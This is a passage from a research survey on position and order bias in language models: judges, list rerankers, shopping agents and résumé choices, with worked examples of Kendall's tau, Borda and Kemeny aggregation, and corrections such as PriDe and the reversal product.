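| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

GPT-5.4 leaned more strongly than its smaller version, so choosing the larger model isn't a reliable precaution. As with preference fairness, verdicts can change with the order even when the distance is small. When Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, the two most biased judges gave nearly the same verdicts (reliability above 0.95), so repetition alone would not have revealed their lean.

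### Human text against model text

Position bias can also hide a preference that a researcher is trying to measure. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prefer things that other models describe. They gave a judge model two descriptions of the same product or scientific paper, one by a person and one by a model, in both orders. Most judges chose the model's text more often, but some also strongly favored one position. Llama-3-8B chose the first text 63% of the time for products and 17% for papers.

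Laurito and colleagues explain the problem with an example. Suppose a judge takes the first text 80% of the time, whatever it says, and chooses on content the other 20% of the time. If it picks the model's text in 90% of those choices, the model's text wins

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

of all comparisons. Showing both orders stops position from favouring either kind of text, but it also makes a strong preference look weak.

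*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed a later version of this experiment, which added film summaries and had five models both write and judge. For 27 runs, the stored data included how often the judge chose the first text. The lowest rate was 10.9%, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries by GPT-4, and the highest was 92.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions by Mixtral.

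Żatuchin counted an item as decided by position if the judge chose the text shown first in both orders or the text shown second in both. The share ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. Chance may explain some of this, but a judge choosing at random would not pick the first text 11% or 92% of the time.

Leaving out the items decided by position changed the model text's share of wins by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 in one run. The judge's preference may have been clearest on the remaining items, so the new share may not apply to the ones left out.

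Żatuchin tested whether models prefer their own text to other models' text and found no clear sign of it across all the data. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, their share of wins was 19.5 points below the average of the comparison runs, but position had decided 72% of those items. On the others, the difference was only about 2 points, in Llama's favour. The runs date from January 2025 and used older judges such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models.

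### Ranking a whole list

A model that ranks a list is order-invariant if it returns the same ranking from every input order. This is harder than always choosing the same winner, because every place in the ranking has to stay the same. Testers usually measure partial agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders, then

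τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and a ranking and its reverse have a tau of −1.

Suppose a model has to sort the four metals from the lowest melting point to the highest, and it receives the list in three different orders:

| Input order | Model's ranking |
|---|---|
| lead, tin, zinc, aluminium | tin, lead, zinc, aluminium |
| aluminium, lead, zinc, tin | lead, tin, aluminium, zinc |
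| zinc, aluminium, tin, lead | tin, zinc, lead, aluminium |

Four items make six pairs. The first two rankings disagree on two pairs, tin and lead and zinc and aluminium, and agree on the other four, so τ = (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The first and third disagree only on lead and zinc, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The second and third disagree on three pairs, so τ = 0. The average τ for this model is 0.33.

The calculation compares the model's rankings with each other, so it needs no answer key, and a model that gives the same wrong ranking every time gets a perfect score of 1. Tau also gives a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top, although a shopper who sees only the first few products would notice only the swap at the top.

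In *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, Bito, Ren and He (2026) had three small open models rank lists of 25 films or books for a user, with each list shown in 20 random orders. They took the rankings directly from the probabilities of the labels, so the same input always gave the same ranking and any change came from the shuffle. The average tau was between 0.58 and 0.70. A list of 25 has 300 pairs, so the rankings from two shuffles of the same list typically ordered about 45 to 63 pairs differently.

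Treating input positions equally doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. One of the correction methods tested learns how a model's choices depend on position and adjusts for it. With Llama-3.2-3B and the film lists, items from every part of the input then reached the top five about equally often, and the method put a relevant item in the top five more often than any other method tested. But its rankings hardly agreed from one shuffle to the next, with a tau of about 0.12, so a single film's place still varied widely with the input order.

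### Combining rankings from shuffled lists

A simple response to an unstable ranking is to shuffle the list several times, have the model rank it each time, and combine the results. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, look for the ranking that disagrees with the model's rankings on the fewest pairs in total, known as the Kemeny ranking. For the three rankings of metals, the votes on each pair are:

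| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| tin before lead | 2 to 1 |
| tin before zinc | 3 to 0 |
| tin before aluminium | 3 to 0 |
| lead before zinc | 2 to 1 |
| lead before aluminium | 3 to 0 |
| zinc before aluminium | 2 to 1 |

The order "tin, lead, zinc, aluminium" follows the majority on every pair and goes against only three votes, the fewest possible. It is also the correct order. Finding the Kemeny ranking of a long list can take a lot of computation, so many researchers use the Borda count instead. In a list of four, each first place earns three points, each second place two, and each third place one. Tin gets 8 points, lead 6, zinc 3 and aluminium 1, so the order is the same.

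Combining rankings from different input orders can't recover a preference the model doesn't have. Suppose a model returns every list in the order it was given, and a tester gives it the three rotations of lead, tin and zinc. Lead comes before tin in two of the three rankings, tin before zinc in two, and zinc before lead in two. All three metals have the same Borda score, and three different rankings tie for the fewest disagreements. The software that combines the rankings has to return one of them, so its tie-breaking rule decides the order.

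Tang and colleagues prove that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, provided the model always gets some pairs right and its other errors are random. If the model makes the same mistake in every order, that condition fails and the combined ranking keeps the mistake. In their tests, GPT-4 sorted ten arithmetic expressions by value, and combining 20 shuffles raised the tau between its ranking and the correct one from 0.835 to 0.896. For Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, tau rose from 0.347 to 0.529. On average, five shuffles gave about two thirds of the gain from 20.

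Bito and colleagues found that combining three shuffles raised agreement between their small models' rankings to 0.72–0.80. But steadier rankings aren't always better. Du (2026), in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, combined four rankings from each of two small open models and checked whether popular and lesser-known items got the prominence their relevance deserved. With both models, combining the rankings improved this balance for films but worsened it for short videos.

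Du also tested whether two shuffles are enough to find the lists on which a model is unstable. If they were, a company could make extra calls only for those lists. Disagreement between two shuffles correlated only weakly with disagreement among four new ones (−0.06 to 0.28). The correlation rose to between 0.60 and 0.72 when Du included the original two shuffles among the four, mostly because this counted the same rankings twice.

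### Search results

Search systems often work in two stages. A fast program finds perhaps 20 or 100 passages that might answer a query and lists the most promising first, and a language model then reranks them. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, placed the relevant passage at each of the 20 positions in such a list. Three existing rerankers did worse when the passage came late, even though two of them had safeguards against position bias.

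Shuffling the whole list had a smaller effect on overall quality. Qiao and colleagues scored rankings from 0 to 100 by how close to the top they placed relevant passages. Across ten sets of queries, First, a reranker with no safeguard, averaged 51.6 when given passages in the search program's order and 49.8 when given them in random order. Their own reranker, trained on passages in varied positions, fell only from 52.4 to 52.0. But it did worse than First when the relevant passage was already among the first four.

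The search program's order is a rough guess at relevance, so a reranker that favours early passages gets some useful information from it. *ResRank* (2026) reports that its reranker did best with passages in the search program's order, worse with a random order and worst with the order reversed. Favouring early passages will therefore raise a reranker's score on a test that uses only the original order, but the reranker may fail on lists in another order, such as news with the latest first.

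Some of the order effect can come from the code that processes the model's output. Qiao and colleagues note that language models sometimes leave passages out of their rankings, and a common fix is to add the missing passages at the end in their original order. The final ranking then keeps part of the input order even if the model has no order bias.

### Picking a score

When a model scores one essay from 1 to 5, a tester can't simply count how often it picks each position. If the scale always runs upwards and most essays are good, a model with no bias will mostly pick the last two positions. In February 2026, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the score from its position by using ten orders of the scale:

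- the five rotations of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5
- the five rotations of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1

Across the ten orders, each score appears twice in each position, so a model that always gives an essay the same score picks each position 20% of the time. If the share of picks for any position differs from 20% by more than expected by chance, the model has a position bias.

Xu and colleagues tested how six open models score chat replies, stories and news summaries. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last score in the list 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first score, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. The test used scales in unusual orders, such as "3, 4, 5, 1, 2", which the models may handle poorly, so the bias on an ordinary scale could be larger or smaller.

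Order can affect which text scores highest. For prompts with four replies or summaries, Xu and colleagues compared the average scores over the ten orders with the average scores from repeating the usual order ten times. The top-scoring text changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes. Repeating the usual order mostly gives the same whole number each time, so texts can easily tie, while averaging over different orders gives finer scores that separate them. GPT-OSS-120B had hardly any position bias overall, but its top-scoring text still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

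Many prompts ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency, and the order of these criteria also affects the scores. In 58 of 60 tests, the score for a criterion depended significantly on its place in the list. The largest difference was 0.80 points on the five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* similarly found that the average score for clarity fell by about 3.5% when clarity was listed last.

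### Shopping agents

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested shopping agents, which are models that choose and buy products for a user, in a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, they made 500 versions of the page with the products in random positions and with random changes to prices, ratings, review counts and tags. Because the positions were random, they could separate the effect of a product's position from the effect of the product itself.

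Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the leftmost column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the two on the right. Allouah and colleagues estimate that if Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often at the top of a middle column. With Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row increased its sales as much as roughly halving its price. With Gemini, the same move would offset a price increase of only about 17%.

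These effects persisted when the agents received the products as a plain text list instead of a picture of the page, and telling them to ignore position made little difference. All three models are from 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

A user who lets an agent choose may get a worse product or pay more for it if the agent's choice depends on the order of the options. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features. Four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, consistently took the first room whatever its features. A hotel always listed second would get no bookings from such a model.

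These results come from simulations. The shop had no real customers and no product pages to open, and the hotel guests were imaginary. The ranking tests used benchmarks and old records of what people had watched or bought. None of the studies measured how much list position harmed real sellers, publishers or job applicants in a deployed system. In practice, the harm would also depend on how the platform orders its list and whether a person checks the model's choice.

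The people or companies being ranked usually can't see the prompt or choose their place in it, and the best place may change without notice. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row of the mock shop to favoring the top. A seller in the bottom row would have lost sales without changing the product.

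## When the order decides the choice, does the model have a preference?

A model that always picks the first of two résumés may have no preference between the candidates and use the order only to break the tie. Or it may slightly prefer one candidate but pick the other when that one comes first, because position affects its choice more than the difference in quality does. The answers look the same either way, but in the second case the order makes the model pick a candidate it would otherwise reject.

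"Preference" here means a pattern of choices. A model prefers tin to lead if it picks tin more often when the two orders of the options are weighted equally, whether or not it wants anything.

### Order effects as indifference

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that a model may answer "A" in both orders of a pair because it is indifferent between the two options and the prompt allows no neutral answer. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a set of 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". The prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They showed each pair in both orders and usually sent each prompt ten times.

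They then looked for a set of utilities, or scores, that would predict the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average utility each have a 50% chance. If one set of utilities predicts the choices well, the model is close to following a single ranking. The largest models came close by another measure too, since they picked x over y, y over z and z over x in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

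On pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to answer A in both orders and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. One example offers GPT-4o a car or a sum of money:

| Sum of money | Choice with the money at A | Choice with the car at A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car |
| $3,000 | money | car |
| $10,000 | money | money |

The order of the options determines GPT-4o's choice only at $3,000, where the two outcomes are presumably close in value. At the other sums, GPT-4o makes the same sensible choice in either order.

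As a broader test, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utilities with and without averaging over the two orders. Across a wide range of models, averaging made the utilities markedly better at predicting choices left out of the fitting. They take this as strong evidence that order effects are "a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality".

### What a better fit can show

The better fit shows that a ranking can exist despite the order effects, but not that the model is indifferent when the order decides its choice. Averaging over the two orders turns every such pair into a 50–50 split, whether the model is indifferent, tends to write A, or favors the first option strongly enough to outweigh a real preference. The utilities have no term for position, so averaging should improve the fit in all three cases.

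Suppose the money has a lead of d over the car, and first place adds a bonus of b. With L(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the chance that the model picks the money is

L(d + b) when the money is first, and L(d − b) when it is second

If b is 3 and d is 0.2, the two chances are 96% and 6%, and their average is 51%. With only 20 answers per pair, nobody could distinguish this from 50%, so the slight preference for the money would look like indifference.

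*DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting the position bias of model judges, estimates the bonus separately from the items' scores. It can't separate them if, for example, the money is always listed first, because a high score for money and a large bonus then predict the same answers. Showing the pair in both orders makes them distinguishable, because a high score favors the money in both orders and the bonus favors it only when it comes first.

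The sums in the car example are also far apart. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, and preferred more money to less, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answered A both times at $3,100, and again at $4,000, it could not be indifferent at all of these sums. A first-place bonus would explain this pattern, because the order would decide whenever the difference in value was smaller than the bonus. A preferential gap, which is Mazeika and colleagues' term for having no settled comparison between two outcomes, would also explain it. Three sums are too few to tell these explanations apart.

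### Résumés and colours of similar quality

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) argue that order can overturn a real preference. They tested three small models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. The models picked the stronger of two résumés for an engineer, nurse, journalist or estate agent in one task, and the better wall colour for a child's room in another.

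They sorted the résumés and colours into four tiers of quality and compared items within each tier. They later repeated the colour test with the larger Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first option at a temperature of 1:

| Model and choice | Highest tier | Second tier | Third tier | Lowest tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
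| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

Every model favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With three options, the models also chose later positions as quality fell, though sometimes they moved only as far as the middle. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three near-white colours.

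This shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model signals indifference by always giving the same answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o leaned towards A across its unclear pairs, but GPT-4o-mini's lean reversed depending on the quality of the options. An indifferent model could still break ties differently for good and bad options, so the shift doesn't rule out indifference. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard, but they note that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle.

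The colour results are based on one pair per tier for each model, so some of the difference between tiers may come from the particular colours. GPT-4o-mini's lowest pair was onyx and obsidian, two near-blacks between which few people would have a strong preference.

The order of the résumés generally mattered more than the candidates' gender. When one candidate was a man and the other a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose whoever was in its favoured position 92.8% of the time, almost as often as when both were the same gender (93.6%). For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 84.3% and 87.6%. All three models favoured women, but usually much less strongly than they favoured a position. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku when it compared the best résumés. It picked the woman 71% of the time and the first candidate 55%.

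### Robust, fragile and indifferent

At temperature 0, all 12 colour pairs gave the same result: the model chose one position at least 98% of the time. This could be a fixed way of breaking ties, or it could hide a preference. To find out, Yin and colleagues sampled the answers again at a temperature of 1, where chance sometimes lets the weaker position win. They define three kinds of preference by how often the model picks option a when both orders appear equally often:

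| Preference for a over b | Share for a at temperature 0 | Share for a at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | about 100% | more than 50% |
| Fragile | about 50% | more than 50% |
| None (indifferent) | about 50% | 50% |

In the paper's worked example, option a has a utility of 5, option b has a utility of 5.1, and whichever is first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins, by 5.2 to 5.1 when a is first and by 5.3 to 5 when b is first, so the slight preference for b never shows in the choices.

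Now suppose that a temperature of 1 adds noise to the first option's utility, drawn evenly from −0.4 to 0.4. When a is first, it wins if the noise is above −0.1. That covers 0.5 of a range 0.8 wide, so the chance is

0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

When b is first, it wins if the noise is above −0.3, and the chance is

0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875

Option b also wins 37.5% of the time when it is second, so over both orders it wins (87.5% + 37.5%) / 2 = 62.5% of the time. If the two utilities were equal, each option would win 75% of the time when first and 25% when second, or 50% overall. But if the noise never exceeded 0.1 in either direction, the first option would still win every time.

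Yin and colleagues collected 600 answers for each of the 12 colour pairs and found a statistically significant preference in eight of them. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. Most of the preferences were small, at 54% to 56%, and the largest was Llama 3 8B's 65% for hot pink over burgundy. They also found a significant preference in five of 12 résumé pairs, the largest at 66%.

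These results show that a model can have a preference even when the order fully determines its choice at temperature 0. They don't show how often this happens, because Yin and colleagues chose pairs on which neither option consistently won. Whether a pair counts as fragile or indifferent also depends on the number of answers sampled. With 600 answers, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a true preference of 51% would usually look like indifference. More samples would probably move some of the remaining pairs into the fragile group.

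A hidden preference may also be a bad one. Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons in which the names swapped résumés. For the repeated résumé test, Yin and colleagues therefore used two names that had little effect on the choice. Otherwise, a preference for a name could have been mistaken for a judgement of the candidate.

### Tests that could separate the two readings

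Order effects are most common on close decisions, but that fits both readings, because a small bonus can overturn only a small preference. They make different predictions in other tests:

| Test | If the model is indifferent | If first place outweighs a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Sample both orders many times at a higher temperature | Each option wins half the time | One option wins more often |
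| Improve one option slightly | That option wins in both orders | The order may still decide |
| Offer a "no preference" answer | The model takes it | The model still picks an option |

In the example with utilities of 5 and 5.1, the order would decide the choice at temperature 0 until the gap between the options exceeded 0.2. Yin and colleagues compared colours from neighbouring tiers, and the better colour won more often than chance. This confirms that a wide enough gap affects the choice, but finding the gap at which the order stops deciding would require testing many small differences in quality.

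Researchers who test people have long argued about whether to offer a neutral answer. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026), a study in which listeners compared processed recordings, included a "no preference" answer, although the international standard for such tests leaves it out. The extra answer helps show whether an even split means that nobody prefers either recording or that half the listeners prefer each. According to the study, researchers still debate the side effects of offering it.

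Models often choose a neutral answer when one is offered, as most did with the résumé pairs in *Beyond the Name*. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends", they did so on 48% to 100% of pairs.

The neutral answers also seem to carry information. Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of values with its choices in moral dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the ranking left out the pairs that the model had answered neutrally. The model's preferences were presumably weakest on those pairs. But "Depends" can also mean that the question lacks detail rather than that the model is indifferent.

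Some models choose the neutral answer too readily. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave models a set of stated preferences and asked whether one item ranked above another. The stated preferences did not always determine the answer. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise the undetermined questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began choosing that option even when the answer was determined. These questions were about other people's preferences, but a model asked about its own choices could overuse a neutral option in the same way.

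### Reporting indifference and still choosing

A model can also correctly report that there is no preference and then choose as if there were one. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models answered as an imaginary user. In one case, the prompt described the user's attitude to risk and said the user had no consistent preference between vivid and muted colours. The model then had to choose between a vivid tangerine phone case and a muted pewter one.

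The attitude to risk should not have affected the choice of colour. But when the prompt said the user had no preference, reversing an unrelated trait like this changed the probability of a choice by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of 477 scenarios, depending on which of five open models answered. When the prompt gave the user a definite preference, the figure was at most 3.6%. In 515 of 800 evaluations with a separate set of questions, the models reported with at least 90% accuracy that the prompt gave no preference, but their choices still shifted by more than 15 points.

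Ren and colleagues measured the effect of the user's traits separately for each order of the options, so their result is not an order effect. It shows that a model's choice between options it has reported as equal can follow an irrelevant cue, and position could be another such cue. This supports the view that order sometimes breaks a tie. It fits less well with the claim that the choice signals indifference, because that signal should not change with the user's appetite for risk.

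The researchers also told two models to take the first option whenever the user had no preference. The unrelated trait still affected the choice on 30% to 90% of the questions, though this rule should have been easy to follow if models had already learned to express indifference by choosing a fixed position. Adding a neutral answer didn't reliably help either. With OLMo-2-32B, it cut the effect of the user's attitude to risk on questions about risk to 13% to 29% of its former size.

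### More than one ranking

Both readings assume that a model has one underlying ranking, in which any two options are either tied or not. Tests of newer models partly support this assumption. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four subject areas. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

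A ranking can predict most choices and still fail systematically on the rest. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open models every pair of items from sets of 50. The models chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and four wordings, with random labels.

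If one ranking plus random noise explains the choices, they must satisfy a simple rule. When a model picks x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, then

P(x over z) ≥ the larger of P(x over y) and P(y over z)

GPT-OSS 20B made intransitive choices. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the analysis with the wording and order held fixed, the inconsistencies remained statistically significant for every model and task.

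A bonus for being listed first still affects choices when the order is held fixed, and it can create a cycle by itself. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 5, 5.15 and 5.3, the item earlier in the alphabet is always listed first, and first place adds 0.2. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. A constant bonus can't produce such a cycle when both orders are pooled with equal weight. Chawla and colleagues also found significant inconsistencies in nearly all cases with the orders pooled, and neither indifference nor a constant bonus explains these.

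They propose that a model holds several rankings, each consistent in itself, and that each answer draws on one of them. If half the answers come from a ranking that puts Ana first and half from one that puts Ben first, repeated sampling of that pair would wrongly suggest indifference, although neither ranking has a tie. To find the separate rankings, a tester has to compare Ana and Ben with other candidates too. The proposal also allows for some random choices, since language models' outputs sometimes include a statement that the choice is random.

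Several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, although Gemma's number was 3.1 for jokes. The rankings don't necessarily represent different values. OLMo 3 7B's effective number was 4.9 for city populations, which have only one correct order, so at least some of its rankings must contain mistakes.

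The proposal also leaves some inconsistencies unexplained. Gemma 4 31B's choices about cities, isotopes and runaway cars broke the rule that choices from a single ranking must follow, yet the analysis found only one ranking in each. Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible causes that they did not model: comparing different pairs on different qualities, and noise that affects several items together.

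## How can order effects be reduced, and are the steadier answers more often right?

A model can give the same wrong answer in every order, so a method for reducing order effects has to make answers change less without making them worse. Some methods correct the model's probabilities or combine its answers from several orders. Others change how the model processes a list or train it on reordered lists.

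### Dividing out a label prior

PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in their 2023 study of label bias, assumes that each letter's probability is a product of two preferences:

P(letter i) ∝ prior for letter i × preference for the option at letter i

The method estimates the prior and removes it in four steps:

1. Take a small sample of questions and ask each one in all K rotations.
2. For each sampled question, take the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the rotations, and rescale the K results to add up to 1.
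3. Average these results over the sample to get one prior for the whole exam.
4. For every other question, divide each letter's probability by its prior and choose the letter with the highest result.

The second step works because each letter is paired with each option once across the rotations. The preferences for lead, tin, zinc and aluminium therefore contribute equally to the geometric means for A and B, so any difference between the letters must come from the prior.

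Suppose a model's preferences are 40% for tin, 30% for lead, 20% for zinc and 10% for aluminium, and its prior is 40% for A and 20% for each other letter. For one order of the list, the correction looks like this:

| | A: lead | B: tin | C: zinc | D: aluminium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 46.2% | 30.8% | 15.4% | 7.7% |
| Prior | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After dividing and rescaling | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

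The model's choice changes from lead to tin. The correction takes little extra compute, because a tester who samples 5% of the questions on a four-option exam makes an average of 1.15 calls per question.

PriDe divides by the same average prior for every question. If all questions had the same prior, this would achieve equal probability, the strictest of the five definitions of order fairness. Real priors may differ between questions, so in practice PriDe mainly helps meet the two conditions that apply to whole exams, equal accuracy and even positions.

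### Averaging over rotations

Another approach is to ask the question in all K rotations of its options and average each option's probability. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure how models update their beliefs on evidence such as coin flips and film ratings. They also proved that it removes one kind of bias completely.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model would give option i without any position bias. Assume that position ℓ adds a fixed amount δ_ℓ to the probability of whatever option stands there. In any one order the observed probabilities add up to 1, and so do the pᵢ, so the K position effects must add up to 0. Over the K rotations, option i takes each position once, and its average probability is

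(1/K) Σ_ℓ (pᵢ + δ_ℓ) = pᵢ + (1/K) Σ_ℓ δ_ℓ = pᵢ

For example, suppose tin's unbiased probability is 40%, and the first position adds 9 points while each of the other three subtracts 3. Tin then gets 49% when it is first and 37% in each other position, which averages to 40%. The same calls also show the bias, because the first position's average over the rotations is 34% (25% plus 9 points), whatever the options are.

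The proof requires the bias to be additive, but PriDe's bias is multiplicative. With the preferences and prior from the PriDe example, averaging gives tin 39.4%, lead 30.0%, zinc 20.3% and aluminium 10.3%, which is close to the true preferences but not exact. Taking the geometric mean of each option's four probabilities and rescaling would recover the true preferences exactly. Neither method is exact when the effect of a position depends on which option is there.

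Averaging over a list's K rotations gives the same result whichever rotation the user typed, because each one produces the same K prompts. But the 24 orders of four options form six sets of rotations, and a list from another set can still give a different average. Software can avoid this by sorting the options alphabetically before rotating them, so it always sends the same four prompts. The method requires K calls per question.

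### Multiplying a list's answers by those of its reverse

Wei and colleagues proposed a combination that takes less compute in 2024. The tester asks the question with the list in its given order and again in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and chooses the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product. It guarantees the same-choice condition only between a list and its reverse, since both give the same products. Rotating the list produces a different pair of prompts, so the answer may change.

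Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, which makes it easy to see what happens to a letter preference. An option at A in the given order is at D in the reverse, so it receives the preferences for both letters. An option at B receives those for B and C. The table shows the totals for four kinds of preference, measured as additions to an option's log score:

| Letter preference | A, B, C, D | Total for an end option | Total for a middle option |
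|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ends over middle | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A over all others | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | −2 |

The first two cancel out, but a preference for the ends remains at full strength, and a preference for A alone becomes a preference for both ends.

Ok and colleagues checked this by adding position preferences of known shape to models' scores on MMLU. Adding a front-to-back or alternating preference didn't change any of the reversal product's answers, but a preference for the ends over the middle remained almost in full. PriDe largely removed every shape they tried. The models' own preferences were mixtures of shapes, and on four-option exams about half of a typical preference remained after the reversal.

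### Fewer changes, and more steady mistakes

In October 2026, Ok and colleagues compared these corrections on 41 open models, using exams with at least three options. They took the probabilities of the letters as the models' answers and applied every correction to the same questions:

| Correction | Accuracy gap by position | Change in flip rate | Model pairs whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy | Change in stable-wrong share |
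|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | −0.8 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | −15.0 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | −15.7 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe and the reversal product narrowed the accuracy gap by similar amounts. Both also cut RStd, the standard deviation of accuracy across option letters, from 6.4 points to 3.6. But PriDe barely changed the flip rate, because the answers to about 3.5% of questions stopped changing with option order while the answers to another 2.7% started to.

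PriDe didn't make model rankings more stable either. Two models can swap places between orders only if some of their answers switch between right and wrong, and nearly as many answers could still switch with PriDe as without it. For little more than one call per question, PriDe gives developers an exam score that depends much less on where the correct answers fall, but it gives almost no help to users who want the same answer when a list is reordered.

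The reversal product steadies individual answers, but the share of questions with a stable wrong answer rose by 6.2 points while accuracy rose by 2.8 points. Of the questions whose answers stopped changing, about 61% settled on the right option and about 39% on a wrong one. Accuracy rose by less than this suggests because it counts every order separately, so a question that goes from right in three of four orders to right in all four adds only a quarter of a question to the total.

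About 38% of the new stable-wrong answers also caused no loss of accuracy, because the model had answered those questions wrongly in every rotation before the correction and merely moved from one wrong option to another. In nine cases out of ten, the answer settled on the option the model had already chosen most often across all the rotations and their reverses. The reversal product therefore mostly stabilises the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

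The corrected answers were also steadier in orders other than those Ok and colleagues had used. In a smaller test with all 24 orders, 4.6% of the questions that were stable after the correction got a different answer on another balanced set of four orders, compared with 14.6% without any correction.

### Comparing final answers instead of probabilities

All these corrections need the probability of each label, which models that reason before answering often don't supply. A developer can still send the question in several orders and compare the final answers. Paruchuri and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and averaged the results over 26 combinations of model, task and kind of reordering:

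| Policy | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once | 1 | 62.9% |
| Ask in two orders, abstain if the answers differ | 2 | 64.8% of answered questions |
| Take the majority over three orders | 3 | 64.8% |
| Take the majority over six orders | 6 | 64.0% |
| Worst order, found with the answer key | 6 | 58.0% |
| Best order, found with the answer key | 6 | 67.4% |

The abstaining policy answered 79.7% of the questions. Its accuracy would fall below 60% if every abstention counted as a wrong answer, so it makes sense only where a person or another model can answer the rest. It caught between 47% and 80% of the text questions whose answers changed across six orders. It can't catch stable-wrong answers, because it doesn't abstain when a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

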